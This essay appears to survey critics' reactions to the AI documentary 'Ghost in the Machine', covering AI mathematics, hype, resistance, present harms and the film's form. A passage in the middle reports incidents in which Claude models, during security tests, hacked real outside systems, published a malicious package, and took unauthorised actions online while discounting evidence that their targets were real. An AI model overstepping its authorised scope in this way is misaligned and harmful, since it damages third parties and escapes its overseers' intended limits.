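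The result on multiplying grids of numbers is perhaps the best reply to Cineccentric's further claim that AI is made "to repeat and reaffirm". The schoolbook method takes about *n*³ steps for two *n*-by-*n* grids, and researchers had spent decades lowering the exponent. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that many were extremely confident it could get arbitrarily close to 2. OpenAI's proof contradicts them by putting the limit at exactly 9/4, whereas a system that could only repeat its sources would have agreed with them.

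Critics at Sundance could not have known about these results, but the claim was already doubtful in January. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs.

Muldowney and Bender make a narrower, valid objection to a speaker in *The AI Doc* who says AI can make images "from scratch", because developers built the image generators from enormous collections of existing pictures, many of them stolen. This affects what companies owe artists, but a system can learn from old work and still produce something new.

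Veatch's statement that computers can't think is also harder to refute than her reviewers' versions of it. If thinking requires understanding or experience, a proof doesn't settle whether computers think. But superintelligence is about ability, and a machine could outperform people at most jobs without any inner life.

The proofs don't establish that general superintelligence is coming either. Aaronson writes of "newly superhuman AI mathematicians" in *Every call* (2026), a comic dialogue, but chess programs have been superhuman for decades and can't do anything else. Mathematics also suits AI unusually well, because a program like Lean can check whether a model's proof works, while nobody has an equivalent way to check whether a model is running a school well.

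Even in mathematics, experts disagree about what AI will do next. The biggest open problem is now P versus NP, which asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow tells readers not to expect AI to settle it soon, whereas Aaronson says nobody knows whether that will take a day or a year. Superintelligence is still a forecast that a reasonable person can doubt, but "fantasy" is now too strong a word for it.

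### Whether companies exaggerate to attract money

Adams describes AGI promises as sales pitches to investors, which fits some of the industry's behaviour well. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, announced in a post that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. He deleted the post after it emerged that the model had found solutions people had already published.

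But a motive to exaggerate doesn't make a claim false. Drug companies profit from saying their drugs work, and some of the drugs do. A year after Weil's blunder, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results in one day, including the Unique Games proof. Aaronson now takes rumours about the AI companies' unreleased mathematics seriously because so many earlier ones were correct.

Hutchinson thinks Veatch's film can "burst the AI bubble". But a crash in AI shares would not show that the technology was fake, because investors can overpay for technology that works, as they did with British railways in the 1840s.

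The charge that companies manufactured the fear of superintelligence is weaker still. In 1951, before there was an AI industry to benefit, Alan Turing said in a lecture that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make today's systems possible, left Google in 2023 to talk freely about the dangers. Companies did not invent the fear, though they may well exploit it because it makes their products sound powerful.

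Hurst finds it absurd that the same people describe AI as a god that will kill us and also cure cancer. But these claims don't contradict each other, since nuclear physics led to both cancer treatments and the atomic bomb.

### Whether AI's spread is inevitable

Tiera Tanksley, who is interviewed in the film, calls it a myth that "our future has already been determined". The Stranger, a Seattle newspaper, says viewers will come away knowing that they are not "doomed to a future of AI overlords". Jonathan Flowers, a philosopher, suggests in the film that people ask why a task needs AI and refuse to use it when there is no good answer.

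Some Americans are already resisting. Zershaaneh Qureshi, an interviewer for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes "AI populists" in her introduction to a 2026 episode. They have mostly protested and voted against data centres. A few people have turned to violence, including a molotov cocktail attack on Altman's house. Voters can stop a data centre in their own town, though the company may build it somewhere else.

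Countries have given up powerful technologies before, as Germany did when it closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023. So Tanksley is right that nothing forces people to accept AI everywhere, but Flowers's advice has limits. A person can decline to use a chatbot, but can't easily refuse when an employer or a welfare office uses AI. Refusing also gets harder as the systems improve. If AI produced only slop, people would lose nothing by giving it up, but a researcher who refuses to use it now may be beaten to a result by someone who uses it.

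This is why Bender's suggestions at the Sundance premiere are more promising than individual refusal. She called for stronger regulation and labour protections that would hold companies responsible for the damage their products cause. Stimpson found the film's late message of resistance unconvincing because Veatch had already argued the downside of AI so strongly.

### Whether present harms matter more

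Veatch would rather people worry about Kenyan data workers and the communities around data centres than about superintelligence. She has a good argument for this, since these people are suffering now and helping them doesn't depend on any forecast. But her argument doesn't show that a future catastrophe deserves no attention, and neither does calling it speculative. Its importance depends on how bad it would be, how likely it is and whether anyone can prevent it.

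Hurst adds that talk of extinction crowds out "very real harms", which he says "go unreported". But one of his own examples, the US Border Patrol's tracking of drivers, comes from an Associated Press investigation. In 2025, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested a related worry in survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the US and Britain. Reading about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. The study didn't measure editors' choices, so Hurst could still be right about some newsrooms.

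He also counts reports of "security breaches by autonomous agents" as hype, but some of those breaches happened. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that one model got into a production database and another published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded. OpenAI had disclosed similar break-ins by its own models the week before.

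Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on September 9, adds a fourth case, from January. In all four cases, the testers told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. The models discounted evidence that the systems they were attacking were real. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The number of transcripts can't be used to estimate how often such incidents happen, because they include many kinds of test and training run besides hacking exercises.

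Anthropic is describing its own products, so some caution is reasonable. But the account is embarrassing for the company, which admits that its first search missed the fourth case. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body with no AI shares to promote, reported a separate incident in August. Its testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, so a configuration mistake cannot explain the unauthorised actions the model took online. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blames poor operational security, but also the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

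These incidents are present harms as well as warnings, so they don't fit Veatch's division between real problems and imaginary ones. They also don't show that AI threatens human survival. The companies had switched off the usual safeguards and asked the models to hack, and the models hacked the wrong targets. It would take much more evidence to show that a future system could do the same on a scale nobody could stop.

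## One-sidedness, AI-made images and length

Critics who agreed about the history still disagreed about whether Veatch had made a good film, and the scores varied just as widely. Chase Hutchinson of TheWrap had one small reservation but called it "a radical, necessary Molotov cocktail of a documentary". Dan Mecca of The Film Stage found it "effective, dispiriting, and disappointingly mundane", as quoted on Rotten Tomatoes' *Ghost in the Machine* (2026) page.

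| Outlet | Score | Main complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Film Threat | 9/10 | None, though it calls the film dense |
| Film Review Daily | Four stars | No change of pace |
| Geek Vibes Nation | 6/10 | Rushed and incomplete |
| Next Best Picture | 5/10 | Bloat, AI-made filler, distracting score |
| Cineccentric | Two and a half stars | Overwhelming amount of information |
| 3 Brothers Film | 4/10 | Unconvincing argument, ugly footage |
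| InSession Film | D+ | Overlong and behind the news |

The critics use different rating scales, and a score may not match the review it accompanies. Cineccentric's critic, for instance, admires most of the film.

Rotten Tomatoes collects reviews, classifies each as favourable or unfavourable, and publishes the favourable share. An early snapshot of its page shows that 83% of 12 reviews (10) were favourable. An online encyclopedia entry from March recorded 79% of 14 (11), and by December 4 the figure was 75% of 20 (15), with an average rating of 7.4 out of 10. With so few reviews, one more unfavourable one would lower the figure to 71%.

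The percentage doesn't measure how much critics liked the film or whether they accepted its thesis. Alan French and Sara Clements believed the film's account of history but gave it low marks. Mansel Stimpson gave the film four stars but called it "not entirely convincing".

### Whether Veatch needed another side

Screen Anarchy's reviewer thinks everyone interested in AI should see the film but would have liked an occasional opposing view, "even one easily debunked". Engadget's reviewer notes that Veatch leaves no room for AI's possible benefits, so AI's supporters could dismiss the film as a hit job. But the reviewer defends her, arguing that technology companies have put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI and pushed it on the public, and that it "should be able to withstand a bit of criticism".

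A film about the harms of AI doesn't need to cover its uses, just as a film about car crashes doesn't need to explain how convenient driving is. But Veatch also argues for a disputed account of where AI came from, and viewers can't judge that account without hearing the objections to it.

The International Cinephile Society's *Sundance 2026 review* (2026) praises Veatch's "intentional neutrality" and describes experts who often conflict with one another. Hardly any other critic saw the film this way. Hyperallergic's *How to Survive AI* calls it a "damning cinematic treatise", Stimpson writes that Veatch never set out to balance risks against benefits, and Dave Giannini found it refreshing that she doesn't hide her view. The Cinephile Society's reviewer also says the film ends with Antonio Gramsci's line about a "time of monsters", whereas Clements and Dove-Viebahn say it opens with that line.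 The line may appear twice, but the review is weak evidence that the film is neutral.

The host of PBS Wisconsin's broadcast also promised viewers "the pros and dangerous cons of AI". Veatch has encouraged this reading, saying in an interview before the premiere, The New Current's *Ghost in the Machine* (2026), that she presents the story and lets audiences form their own conclusions. But in the same interview she calls the film "a necessary critique" and hopes that viewers will "reject this techno dystopia".

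Veatch was more direct when Filmmaker asked whether she had contacted Silicon Valley for a response. She said the industry's views already fill the newspapers and "I wouldn't trust a story that featured their voices". She thinks films that include technology executives end up with the conclusion "let the boys keep building their toys".

The other AI documentary at Sundance, *The AI Doc*, offers some support for this. Its director did interview the heads of AI companies, but Muldowney and Bender complain that he did not check his speakers' claims. They also cite a Variety report that publicity staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind were impressed. If their description is fair, access to executives helped the film's publicity more than its rigour.

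But this answers only part of the complaint, because executives aren't the only people who disagree with Veatch. A historian of statistics with no financial stake in AI could have told her which methods are older than eugenics. Sam Altman and Elon Musk do appear in the film, but in archive clips that Veatch selected, so they don't get to reply to its arguments.

Veatch also told The New Current that she wanted to move the conversation from AI's pros and cons to "who decides?" This is a good question, and her critics mostly don't address it. People who live beside a data centre may have had no say in whether a company built it. Yet whoever decides still has to weigh the pros and cons. A town council with the power to refuse a data centre would want to know how much water the centre would use and how much tax it would pay.

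Jason Gorber of POV Magazine felt the film was at times "preaching to a choir". Veatch told anlen and Cizek that Trump voters had watched it and that "their hearts are changed". She said this before the premiere, so she must have meant people at private viewings, and she didn't say how many. In *Ghost In The Machine asks the big questions of our time*, a five-star review for the Camden New Journal, Carrier thinks Veatch avoided making a "polemic lecture". But Carrier also recommends a solar-powered AI system from a firm called empathy.ai, so even this enthusiastic reviewer wasn't ready to refuse the technology after seeing the film.

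### AI-made images in a film against AI

Near the end of the film, Jonathan Flowers advises asking why anything needs AI. By then the audience has watched a good deal of AI-generated video. A copy of the Kool-Aid Man, a cartoon jug that advertises a soft drink, greets adoring fans at a technology conference. About two-thirds of the way through the film, men in a glittering ballroom guzzle red liquid. "Drinking the Kool-Aid" is American slang for blindly accepting a cult's beliefs, so the joke is that the industry believes its own publicity.

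Hutchinson, who otherwise loves the film, thinks the AI-made scenes weren't always necessary. He sees a dark irony in AI-made pictures of data centres consuming the world, but says a human artist could have drawn them, which would have been "more ideologically consistent" in a film that endorses rejecting AI. Clements calls the use of AI hypocrisy and says Veatch used it to fill gaps in her footage. The In Review Online critic finds the closing appeal to resist AI "especially limp" because Veatch did not resist it herself. The critic allows that a small budget may have made AI tempting but still sees "dubious complacency".

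anlen and Cizek put Flowers's question to Veatch directly and asked why her film needed AI. She gave two answers. The images are punchlines to the talk about superintelligence. She also compares them to the work of feminist video artists, who took over the style of a male-dominated culture in order to criticise it. Dara Birnbaum's *Technology/Transformation: Wonder Woman* (1978–79) is a well-known example. Birnbaum took television footage of the heroine spinning into her costume and repeated it until the glamour looked mechanical.

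The comparison works best if Veatch, like Birnbaum, reused pictures that already existed. The 3 Brothers Film critic says she did, and that nobody generated the AI footage for the film. Adams, writing for the festival after the premiere, describes motifs from the archive clips going into a generator and coming out distorted, such as water bottles on a conference stage that reappear as mutants. That sounds as if the footage was made for the film. Both accounts could be true of different clips. The difference matters because generating a new clip, unlike copying an old one, adds a little to the demand for the servers that the film condemns.

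Only some of the film's AI images pass Flowers's test. A film that accuses a video generator of producing sexist and ugly pictures needs to show some of them, and a human artist can't supply that evidence. But a picture of a data centre eating the planet doesn't need AI. Veatch seems to have moved closer to her critics' view, since she replaced more of the AI images with stock footage after Sundance.

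The 3 Brothers Film critic objects instead that Veatch leaves her artistic argument to footage she doesn't control. Satire can fail this way, because for a viewer who simply enjoys the dancing jug, the clip works as an advertisement for the generator.

### The corner labels

Throughout the film, a label in the top right corner of the screen reads either "AI" or "NOT AI". Veatch had assumed everyone could tell which pictures were artificial, but her friends and family couldn't. During a phone call with Keira Havens, the associate producer, she decided to mark the real footage, and later marked the AI footage too.

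Nearly all of the film carries the "NOT AI" label, and Veatch came to like its effect on the genuine clips. She told Filmmaker that as the speeches and politics on screen get stranger, the label reassures viewers that "yes, this dystopia is real". She also uses the phrase as a slogan for rejecting generative AI as a creative tool and had it printed on badges and tote bags.

French liked the labels, one of the few formal choices he praised. He thought that seeing real and generated footage side by side reminds people how close the technology has come to realism, and he expected propagandists to exploit it. Cineccentric's critic found the labels a good but slightly polemical teaching device, while Clements found them a gimmick. Stimpson thought them unnecessary because anyone could tell which images were real. Veatch's friends and family could not, though, and Stimpson was reviewing the later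 version, which had fewer AI images to identify.

Gorber noticed a deeper problem with the labels, which require viewers to take the filmmaker's word for what is real. In Review Online's critic reports that at least one clip, of a hand holding a wine glass, is "clearly AI-generated" but carries the "Not AI" label. No other reviewer mentions it, and the critic was judging by eye, a method that had failed Veatch's friends. If the critic is right, though, this is worse than a typing error, because a false "Not AI" label gives viewers a reason to stop checking a clip they might have remained suspicious of without a label.

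### Length, density and sound

French thought two hours was too long for the topics discussed. Louisa Moore, in Screen Zealots' *Ghost in the Machine* (2026), compares watching the film to a corporate training session that you can't leave. She also calls it "oddly toothless", though others accuse it of being a polemic. She thinks it contains so many facts that its warning loses force.

Other critics wanted a longer film. Screen Anarchy's reviewer, who found it "by turns exhaustive and exhausting", suggests a longer running time or a series in three or four parts. Giannini would prefer ten hours, though he suspects that Veatch would have to keep adding chapters. Gorber wants the film to be more concise but also to include more on the African workers who train AI systems.

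These seemingly contradictory requests come from the same problem, which is that the film has too many people for its running time. Veatch recorded more than 100 hours of conversation, according to The Utah Review, and the credits list 38 people. If they had shared the original 110 minutes equally, with no archive footage or narration, each would have had less than three minutes, which is enough to state a conclusion but rarely enough to show how someone reached it. A series or fewer subjects would have helped, but Veatch had little time to choose between these options because she was editing between school runs and at night to meet the Sundance deadline.

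Hutchinson found the film's speed exhilarating but admitted that it could overwhelm others. Muldowney and Bender write that the film "gives you time to sit with" its information, but Bender already knew much of the material and appears on screen explaining it.

Stimpson saw the shorter, 96-minute cut and still thought it felt longer than it was, because it has no pauses for viewers to take a breath. He counted a prologue and six chapters, while January reviewers had counted eight chapters, so Veatch may have removed or merged some.

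Meredith Taylor had the most extreme reaction. In her Filmuforia piece, *Ghost in the Machine* (2026), she says she found the film "bitty and unfathomable" and therefore asked ChatGPT to write the review. ChatGPT wrote everything after her opening sentence, so the rest isn't evidence of what she thought.

Reviewers were less divided about the sound. When Altman or Mark Zuckerberg says something Veatch considers revealing, the soundtrack often repeats the key phrase at a falling pitch until it sounds demonic. Gorber calls this "a step too far" and says it soon becomes tedious. The 3 Brothers Film critic associates it with cheap television docudramas. Stimpson, who reviewed the shorter version, calls it "silly", so the effect remained after the cuts. Dove-Viebahn, however, thinks it reinforces the film's points. The effect does make the speakers sound sinister, but it would do so whatever they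 were saying. It also makes the missing counterarguments more noticeable, because the film distorts the executives' voices without giving them a chance to reply.

Fewer critics objected to the look of the interviews. Nonfics' *Sundance Roundup* complains that the Zoom calls make the film look like a product of the pandemic, and that the human side of the argument deserved something more physical. In Review Online's critic, who was harsh about the editing, thought the grainy webcam footage had a human touch next to the glossy AI images.

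### Whether it was already out of date

French criticises the film as dated, under the headline "Already Behind the Times". He points to government memes near the end that were more than a year old in January, and to the chapter on data centres, a subject that even a fictional film, *Eddington*, had already covered. He concedes that no documentary can keep up with AI.

French had praised the historical research but criticized the later chapters. Muldowney and Bender reply that "historical contextualization does not expire", which is true but doesn't address his criticism.

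Critics differed on how much of the film seemed new. Engadget's reviewer had heard most of it before. Dennis Hartley, who gave it three stars in Den of Cinema's *SIFF 2026*, called the poorly paid data work in Africa the "biggest revelation", and the interviews with workers enraged him. He saw the film in May, when it should have seemed more dated than it did in January. The old memes do little harm because the film is a history, but its dismissal of superintelligence has aged much worse because it depends on what AI can do.

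### Whether it ends with a call to action

Giannini writes that "there does not seem to be a call to action", and the Cinephile Society's reviewer found the ending abrupt and unresolved. But Screen Anarchy's reviewer thinks the film "undoubtedly succeeds" as a call to action. Clements, who didn't admire the film, describes a hopeful ending in which interviewees insist that people can still challenge and dismantle these systems. All four reviewed the film at Sundance, so the later cuts can't explain the disagreement.

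Kandalaft (2026), in *Ghost in the Machine offers a critical deep dive*, gives the most specific account, writing that Veatch encourages viewers to push for regulation, avoid automation when they can, and invest in community and human connection. But Kandalaft begins by quoting Adams's article for the festival, and her list closely matches what Adams reports Emily Bender told the audience after the premiere, so some of it may come from that discussion rather than the film. The film does include Flowers's advice to refuse AI and Tiera Tanksley's assurance that the future isn't fixed.

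The critics probably differ over what counts as a call to action. Veatch asks people to resist, but no reviewer mentions her asking them to support a particular law, campaign or organisation. She told The Utah Review that the film "doesn't have the answers", and that she hopes people will come out of it, put on a "Not AI" badge and decide not to take any more. That ending would satisfy a viewer who came for encouragement, but not Giannini, who wanted to know what to do next.
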